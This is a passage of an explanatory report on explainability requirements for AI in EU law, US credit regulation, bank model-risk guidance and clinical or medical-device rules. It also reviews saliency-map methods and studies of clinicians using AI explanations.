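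Their analysis also appeared before the final text of the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to an explanation. Nannini traces the idea to a European Parliament committee, which suggested it in September 2022. The Council left it out of its position that November, but Parliament included it in its negotiating position in 2023, and it became Article 86.

Nannini reads the final text more strongly, as legally requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in the capacity for explanation. In his reading, Article 13 requires providers to make outputs interpretable so that decisions based on them can be explained under Article 86. This makes sense because an employer who buys a screening system cannot explain a rating if the seller has provided no means of doing so.

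The Act's wording gives less support to this link between Articles 13 and 86. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could argue that the duty to explain belongs only to the employer. Nannini himself acknowledges that the Act neither defines a sufficient explanation nor gives metrics for judging one, and he warns that providers could offer token transparency while keeping their systems opaque. He cites the exam-monitoring case to show that compliance is possible without XAI.

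The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The Act requires that deployers can interpret outputs and that some affected people receive an explanation, but it does not prescribe a method. Panigutti and colleagues are right that no article makes XAI compulsory in every high-risk system. But a bank whose complex credit model largely decides who gets a loan would struggle to meet these requirements without some way of explaining the model's outputs. Even Nannini's stronger reading concerns the capacity to explain outputs and does not oblige a provider to identify the computations inside a neural network.

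### What practitioners expect

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with people working in the field about how they understood these requirements. The researchers approached 50 candidates and interviewed the eight who agreed, between December 2024 and March 2025. All eight were based in Europe and had at least five years' experience in law, policy or AI development. They included a legal researcher, consultants, a data engineer and two research scientists specialising in language processing and explainable AI. The researchers grouped the answers into themes.

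The interviewees agreed that an explanation has to suit its audience, but said the field has no standard definition of explainability. One thought tools such as SHAP were too technical for most end-users. Several complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and that companies lack staff who can use explanation methods properly. Some expected companies to respond with superficial explanations that formally satisfy the rules. They wanted clearer standards, requirements adapted to each sector, and supervised schemes in which companies could test their approach to compliance.

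These answers are useful evidence of what practitioners find confusing, but weak evidence of how companies will behave. The sample was small and included nobody who worked for a bank. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so interviewees who feared superficial compliance were making a prediction. The interview guide was also slanted toward one side of the dispute. Its background note stated that people consider explainability essential to meeting the Act's requirements, and that Article 13 obliges providers to make a system's operation and outputs explainable to relevant stakeholders. Article 13 refers to deployers interpreting outputs, which is narrower.

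Interviewees were also asked whether explainability conflicts with priorities such as performance and how to balance "this tradeoff". Two said that more interpretable models are less accurate, which Nannini notes is debated. The question may have encouraged that answer.

The interviewees recommended research on explanations designed around users' needs and on methods that combine accurate models with simpler explanations of them. No interviewee whom Dhaini and colleagues quote calls for more study of model internals. If companies follow this advice, the Act would create demand mainly for better explanations for users.

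### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

Under the amended Article 113, the duties on interpretation, oversight and documentation apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives private companies a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigning an opaque model, even if a more readable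 one becomes available.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendments did not postpone it, so on the wording of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 111 appears to exempt both providers and deployers of systems introduced before the high-risk duties begin, which include every credit or hiring system now in use. If a refused applicant invoked Article 86 before December 2027, the lender or employer would probably cite this exemption.

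Guidance could settle some of the other questions. Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on documentation, interpretation and oversight, but sets no deadline. It does not specifically mention Article 86, but it also requires guidance on how the Act relates to other EU law, which could cover the overlap with the GDPR. The guidelines must take account of technical standards, which may show providers more precisely what a sufficient explanation contains.

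## Credit decisions and bank model-risk rules

The EU regulates credit scoring through a law on AI. In the United States, a bank's credit model is subject mainly to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a consumer-protection law from the 1970s, and to guidance from bank supervisors. ECOA requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Supervisors expect banks to test, document and oversee the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. A bank can comply with ECOA and still manage model risk poorly, or the reverse.

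### What counts as a specific reason

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets detailed rules for applying ECOA. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. The same duty applies to other "adverse actions", such as closing one customer's account.

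It is not specific enough for a lender to say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The loan officer may know only that the applicant scored 170 and needed 200, but the applicant learns nothing about their own file from those numbers. The lender also can't leave out a principal reason just because it would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB's official commentary gives the age of a car as an example of such a reason.

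The commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A bank whose model has hundreds of inputs therefore needs a way to choose which ones to cite.

### From the score to the notice

Suppose a bank uses a scorecard with five factors and a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scores 170. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The figures here are invented, with the applicant's shortfall in brackets.

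| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among narrow passes | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 (25) | 50 (30) |
| Card balances | 35 | 45 (10) | 70 (35) |
| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 35 (20) | 40 (25) |
| Past delinquencies | 60 | 40 (none) | 55 (none) |
| Income | 40 | 37 (none) | 45 (5) |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 260 |

If the bank prints two reasons, they are credit history and recent inquiries when it compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, or card balances and credit history when it compares the applicant with all applicants. The bank then matches each factor to a phrase, often one from the sample form in Regulation B, such as "limited credit experience" or "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". Regulation B does not require the bank to print the points.

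Both notices would be acceptable, but they would lead the applicant to try to improve different things. One does not mention card balances, even though scoring the average among all applicants on that factor would have added 35 points and secured the loan.

A gradient-boosted model has no table of points, so the bank has to estimate how much each input contributed to the applicant's score before it can rank the inputs. It usually does this with a feature-attribution method such as SHAP. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. This is easy to check for a scorecard but much harder for a model in which the effect of one input depends on the others, because no factor has its own score to compare.

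Another difficulty is that the reasons listed in a notice can depend on how the bank groups the model's inputs. A model might use forty measures of how someone uses credit cards, all of which fit the phrase "card balances". If the bank adds up their contributions before ranking them, card use may come first, but if it ranks each measure separately, card use may not appear in the notice at all.

### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

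The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which set out its reading of the law for the agencies that enforce it. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty to give reasons to lenders that used complex algorithms in any aspect of a credit decision. The CFPB added that a lender could not defend itself by saying it did not understand its own methods.

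The CFPB went further in a footnote, saying that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. This came close to requiring that explanations be faithful to the model. A law firm's commentary on JD Supra concluded that lenders should understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, even if they bought the models from someone else.

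In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that a lender using AI could not tick reasons on the sample form's checklist unless they accurately and specifically identified why it had refused credit. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of their spending, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to identify the behaviour that led to the cut.

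The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. Krieg DeVault report that the CFPB's general grounds were that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that exceeds the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. These grounds concern when an agency should issue guidance, not whether lenders may give inaccurate reasons, which ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still forbid.

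The withdrawal removed the CFPB's stated position that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can keep using the documents in litigation. A refused applicant could therefore still cite the 2022 footnote in court as a persuasive reading of the law, but a bank has less reason to fear that the CFPB will act on it.

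### What supervisors expect banks to know

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 described three parts of validation: checking that a model is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened.

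A model is conceptually sound if there is good reason to expect it to work. A validator examining a scorecard can ask why recent credit inquiries should predict default, whether the data support that link, and whether the weight has the expected sign. This is harder with a gradient-boosted model, because a validator can review every choice the developers made and still not know what the model has learned.

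On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the three parts of validation but acknowledged the problem with conceptual soundness. The agencies write that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

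The agencies do not define interpretability measures. A chart showing how predicted risk changes with income would presumably count, as would a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all applicants. A study of the model's internals might also count. But the word "or" lets a bank choose benchmarking instead. The bank could run its new model alongside the old scorecard and find that they differ on 3% of applicants, without learning why.

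The main changes are as follows.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | Banks of all sizes under the Federal Reserve and OCC; the FDIC applied it from $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of "model" | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no underlying theory |
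| Conceptual soundness | Review of design, theory and data | The same, with interpretability measures or benchmarking as possible alternatives to theory |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Departing from the guidance | Not a breach of law, but examiners often criticised it | No criticism for the departure alone |

The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business for its size. State supervisors fill part of the gap for smaller banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

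The agencies also state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards. In a footnote, they keep their power to act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. KPMG likewise read the change to mean that criticism must be tied to such a violation or practice, not just to a departure from the guidance.

This gives ECOA an indirect role in supervision. If a bank sends applicants false reasons for its credit decisions because nobody there understands its model, it breaks the law, and its supervisor can act on the poor model management that caused the violation. But the supervisor has little basis for objecting that staff never found out what the model had learned if the bank's notices are accurate and its losses are modest.

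The OCC also announced in April that it had rescinded its specific guidance on credit models, a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models that included an appendix on safety and compliance issues. The general principles of SR 26-2 still apply to these models. They include "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. A bank that takes this seriously has to employ people who can critically analyze a gradient-boosted model, and they will want tools for doing so.

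### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 applies to conventional statistical models and AI models, but a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its own risk management.

In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC (2026) said that the agencies planned "in the near future" to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments and can lead to new guidance. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan in the ABA Banking Journal (2026). By late November 2026, the agencies did not appear to have issued the request. The FDIC has published a separate request, but it concerns examinations of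 banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC acted first and on its own, releasing a framework on 4 November to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term the federal government adopted for AI in an executive order that autumn. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Examiners may use it to adapt their work to the consequences of each use of AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

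Explainability is one of several factors in the framework for rating the risk of a use, along with how easily the bank can reverse a decision and how much autonomy the system has. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the test as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as adverse action notices. For a lender that uses a language model, the examiner's idea of explainability therefore comes from the lender's duty to the applicant. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

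Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The OCC did not overlook the need for reasons, since it refers to adverse action notices. The group has a stronger case on enforcement, because a poor explainability rating does not oblige a bank to do anything.

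The framework also covers validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, with adjustments for systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Steptoe adds that validating such a system once may not be enough. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists techniques including adversarial testing, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave), and the use of one language model to judge another, all of which a bank can do by studying outputs.

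In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three US agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times). An audit trail records what an agent did and which data it used, but it doesn't necessarily show why the underlying model chose that action. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised this problem in November, when he said that developers struggle to make their models "explainable" (*Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, CNA). He was describing a risk, not announcing a rule.

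### Supervisors outside the United States

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles for model risk management, SS1/23, in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. A bank must sort its models into tiers by importance and complexity. When judging the complexity of newer techniques, it may consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent a model is. An opaque model can therefore be placed in a higher tier and face more demanding validation, which gives the bank a reason to explain the model or choose a simpler one.

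SS1/23 has no exclusion like the American one. Its definition of a model includes quantitative methods whose outputs are qualitative, which is broad enough to cover many uses of a language model.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, is more explicit. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions. It expects them to consider explainability in proportion to the risk. A Canadian bank that uses a language model in lending will therefore have to rate and validate it under the same system as its scorecards.

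In *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues found that existing guidance on model risk was mostly high-level and often addressed explainability only implicitly. They also judged current explanation methods to be inaccurate or unstable in some cases. If supervisors insisted on full explainability, banks might have to give up models that perform better. They suggested that supervisors could accept less explainable models when the gain in performance justifies it and other safeguards limit the risk. For models that determine a bank's capital requirement, these safeguards could include restricting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or setting a minimum for the calculated requirement.

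Bank supervisors can accept a substitute for an explanation of a model because they care about the losses it might cause. A minimum capital requirement, for example, protects depositors even if nobody understands the model. But it doesn't help refused applicants learn what counted against them, and Regulation B doesn't let lenders substitute something else for that explanation.

### How far each duty reaches into the model

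Model risk management comes closer to requiring an understanding of what the model itself has learned. Suppose a bank's model gives lower scores to people who have recently moved. The bank may accurately give "length of residence" as a reason on every notice it sends. A validator who examines conceptual soundness should also ask why moving house would predict default, and might discover that the model is using it as a stand-in for something else, such as recent immigration.

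But banks in the United States can now largely decline to make this more searching inquiry. The duty to applicants is narrower but legally binding, and it demands some faithfulness because the reasons given must be the real ones. Neither the inquiry nor the duty requires anyone to examine weights or activations. The validator in this example could find the problem by comparing groups of applicants, and the staff who write the notices need only an estimate of how much each input mattered.

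SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which covers nearly all frontier models. It suggests interpretability measures for models such as gradient-boosted trees. This gives banks that want to follow it a reason to pay for better explanations of those models, but not of language models. British and Canadian supervisors leave more room for demand for explanations of language models, although they do not require banks to study model internals either.

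ECOA has no exclusion for generative AI. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would have to state the factors that actually led to each refusal, and it could not safely rely on the model's own explanation. As written, this requirement is a stronger demand for faithful explanations of a frontier model than anything in the supervisory guidance.

A bank can easily avoid the problem by using the language model to read payslips and bank statements, passing the figures to a scorecard, and taking the reasons for its decision from the scorecard. It would still need to check that the language model had read the documents correctly, which staff can do by comparing the figures with the originals.

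Many banks rent access to language models whose developers keep the weights private, so a bank that wanted to examine a model's internals often could not. It would have to persuade the developer to do the research or choose another supplier. Because of the exclusion, the bank can no longer support its request by saying that its supervisors expect the evidence.

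## Clinical and medical-device AI

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions may be exempt from medical-device regulation if it lets them check the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. American lenders, by contrast, must give reasons for refusing credit whatever model they use.

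### When clinical software counts as a device

The agency sets out its reading of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a practice guideline.
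- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

To meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

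One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It shows the clinician how the patient's details match the criteria in a named practice guideline, and the clinician can read the guideline and disagree.

When a model estimates risk from two hundred entries in a patient's record, its developer cannot cite a clinical guideline as the basis for the estimate. The developer can describe the training data and the validation studies, but that information is about the model in general. The FDA writes that a clear view of how the logic "was applied for the patient" will help clinicians, but does not make it a separate requirement. It accepts machine learning as a general approach, and it lets developers enable independent review in other ways. The guidance therefore leaves open whether a list of the most influential inputs would be enough, and how faithful that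 list would have to be.

The 2026 guidance replaced a version from 2022. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the old policy required software to offer a list of recommendations, rather than a single one, to stay outside device regulation. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Predictive models often produce one risk estimate, so more of them can now avoid regulation, provided that clinicians can review the basis for the estimate.

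In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's Faruq and Deoras explained that the agency now considers urgency under the condition on independent review instead of the condition on recommendations. A clinician in a hurry has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to follow it uncritically. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged and that the FDA still has not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

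The FDA's own examples show how small changes to a product can alter its status.

| Software for clinicians | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a patient with kidney failure to guideline treatments | Not a device | The clinician can check the match |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not enforce device rules | One appropriate output, with a basis the clinician can review |
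| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for independent review |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Specific and urgent output |
| Locates a suspected nodule on a scan | Device | Analyses a medical image |

The exclusion gives developers a commercial reason to make their software's recommendations reviewable. It only weakly guarantees that clinicians will review them, because the statute depends on what the software is intended to do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. Software that analyses medical images is a device however well its developer explains it, so the exclusion gives that developer no reason to make it explainable.

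### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The phrase "when available" allows for devices whose makers cannot supply that explanation.

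The more detailed document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what companies should submit to the FDA and how they should manage a device throughout its life. The FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. To address this, it mostly asks for information about the device and its performance. A company should state that the device uses AI, describe the inputs and outputs, explain how the AI serves the intended use, and say how much of the clinical work it automates. The company should also test the device on different groups of patients and plan for changes in the data after launch. If users can turn on a visual overlay, such as a heat map, the company should describe that too.

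These recommendations are not binding. The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, satisfied the FDA without explaining its individual outputs. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. If the images are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in twelve months. No clinician has to interpret the images first.

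The FDA authorised the system in 2018 based on a clinical study. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018), Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites and compared the system's results with those of an expert reading centre. The system detected 87.2% of people who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, exceeding the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

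The FDA then created a category for such devices and set "special controls", conditions that every product in it must meet. Makers must provide data on how accurate each type of result is, test whether staff can use the device properly, and supply a training programme. The label must summarise clinical performance and warn about factors that make images unreliable. Makers must also document the algorithm for the FDA, but they do not have to tell the patient or clinic why the software referred one person and not another.

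A specialist can examine the eyes of anyone the system refers, so a false alarm is fairly easy to correct. A missed case is harder to catch, because the patient may not have another test for a year. The clinic can learn from the label roughly how often the system misses cases, but not which patients it missed.

The FDA still regulates imaging software this way. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports a final order on software that analyses pictures from a swallowed capsule camera. The order includes special controls against risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

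### Disclosure in electronic health records

Many predictive tools reach clinicians through electronic health record software, which the federal government certifies under a separate programme. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. ONC, the office that runs the programme, added requirements for predictive tools in a 2024 rule called HTI-1.

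The rule defines these tools broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers do not have to include such a tool in a certified product, but if they do, they must give users enough technical information to judge whether the tool is fair, valid and safe.

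The rule calls this information "source attributes", and people in the industry often call the result a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether the tool uses particular demographic data. Users must be able to access a plain-language description from within the software. A nurse could learn from the description that a sepsis model was trained only on adults, and disregard its score for a child, but the description would not explain why the model gave a particular adult a high score.

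ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would remove the model-card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC's grounds are the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison suggests why usefulness is hard to prove, since a card can inform a hospital's choice of product even if few clinicians read it at the bedside. In late August 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described the removal as a proposal. According to the *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would take effect on the final rule's effective date, so developers have to keep providing the information until then.

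### Medical devices under EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and a parallel regulation covers laboratory tests. Neither exempts software just because a clinician can review its recommendations. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body must then examine it before sale, and the maker must provide clinical evidence, a risk analysis and instructions for use.

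The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic imaging software therefore falls under both laws. Its provider must meet the AI Act's duties on interpretable outputs and human oversight as well as the device rules. The provider can put the evidence for both in one set of technical documentation, which the notified body can assess in one procedure.

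In that procedure, a notified body could use its last-resort power to access an imaging device's trained model. It might still learn little about the model's internals, because it could use the access just to run more tests.

Patients have limited legal rights to an explanation of medical AI. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, which do not include ordinary medical imaging. If a radiologist makes the diagnosis with the software's help, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions usually do not apply either. National medical law may still entitle the patient to an explanation of the diagnosis from the radiologist, but that explanation does not cover how the model works.

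The 2026 amendments gave makers of medical devices until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's duties. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act whose detailed requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead introduce those requirements through device law, so makers might eventually face a different version of the duties on interpretation and oversight.

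### Saliency maps

Developers who want to explain an imaging result usually offer a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Saliency maps are the image counterpart of feature attribution for tabular data.

A common method, Grad-CAM, works on networks that convert an image into a stack of small grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Suppose the network gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would rise if the values in the grid increased slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results and discards the negative values:

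map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here each A is a grid of activations and each w is its weight. The software then stretches the map over the X-ray. In a typical network the grids have only 7 × 7 cells, so the overlay is blurry. Grad-CAM uses model internals but reduces them to a location, so it can highlight the lower left lung without revealing what the network detected there.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the model has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to classify images. A faithful map should then change drastically. Grad-CAM's maps did, but some other methods produced almost the same picture because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues,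 2026) lists the failure to run such checks as a common pitfall in research on model internals too.

Other tests compare the maps with regions that radiologists have marked. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues tried eight methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps highlighted the abnormality, changed when the model's weights were randomised, and stayed consistent across retrained models and different architectures. Every method failed at least one test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224 at locating collapsed lungs, while a network trained to outline them scored 0.404.

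Saporta and colleagues reached a similar result in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2022). Of the seven saliency methods they tested, Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it located disease less accurately than radiologists did, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape.

A map can be faithful to the model even if it agrees poorly with radiologists. If a model has learned to recognise the portable X-ray machine that hospitals use for very sick patients, a faithful map will highlight the machine's label instead of the lungs. Conversely, a map that highlights the diseased area may reassure a clinician even if the model responded to something else there, such as a chest tube inserted to treat the disease.

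### Trials with clinicians

Even an imperfect map could be useful if it helped clinicians notice the model's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study published in JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

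The researchers asked each participant to diagnose two cases without AI and six with it. They randomly assigned 231 people to see only the model's predictions and 226 to see the predictions with heat maps. In three of the six AI cases, the model was deliberately biased. One version rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to pneumonia, which gave clinicians who understood the maps a reason to distrust the prediction.

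Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Their accuracy then changed as follows.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm. The study also used written cases, so mistakes had no consequences and clinicians could not re-examine the patient. But the biases were crude and the maps highlighted areas away from the relevant anatomy, which should have made the errors easier to spot than many real ones.

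Later studies suggest that explanations influence clinicians whether or not the advice is good. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some advice came with the relevant part of the image marked, and some with similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked images and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The study compared two types of explanation with each other, so it does not establish that either is better than none.

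In *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues gave 116 dermatologists a system that marked and named suspicious features of skin lesions. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with predictions alone, and to 73.2% with explanations. The last increase was not statistically significant, although the explanations made the dermatologists more confident and trusting. They all worked through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

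Hur and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on trust outside imaging, in *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations Reveals Effects on Clinical Decision Behaviour*. They asked 63 doctors how much blood to order before an operation, showed them a model's advice, and measured how far they moved towards it. On a scale where 1 means complete acceptance, the average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a chart of influential inputs, and 0.73 with both the chart and an explanation in clinical language. More acceptance helps patients only if the advice is better than the doctor's first judgment.

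### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned of this problem in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but clinicians have to guess which features in those areas mattered, and they tend to assume it was the ones they would have used themselves. The three therefore doubted that current methods could justify a decision about an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients, and compared AI to drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe on the evidence of trials without fully understanding how they work.

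Some defenders of explanations appeal to what clinicians owe their patients. In *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), Amann and colleagues argued that leaving out explainability threatens core values of medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. Reddy replied to the critics in *Explainability and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022), defending explanations as a basis for clinicians' trust. These arguments show why a good explanation would be valuable, but they don't justify a heat map that doesn't help clinicians recognise errors, because trust in a wrong prediction harms the patient.

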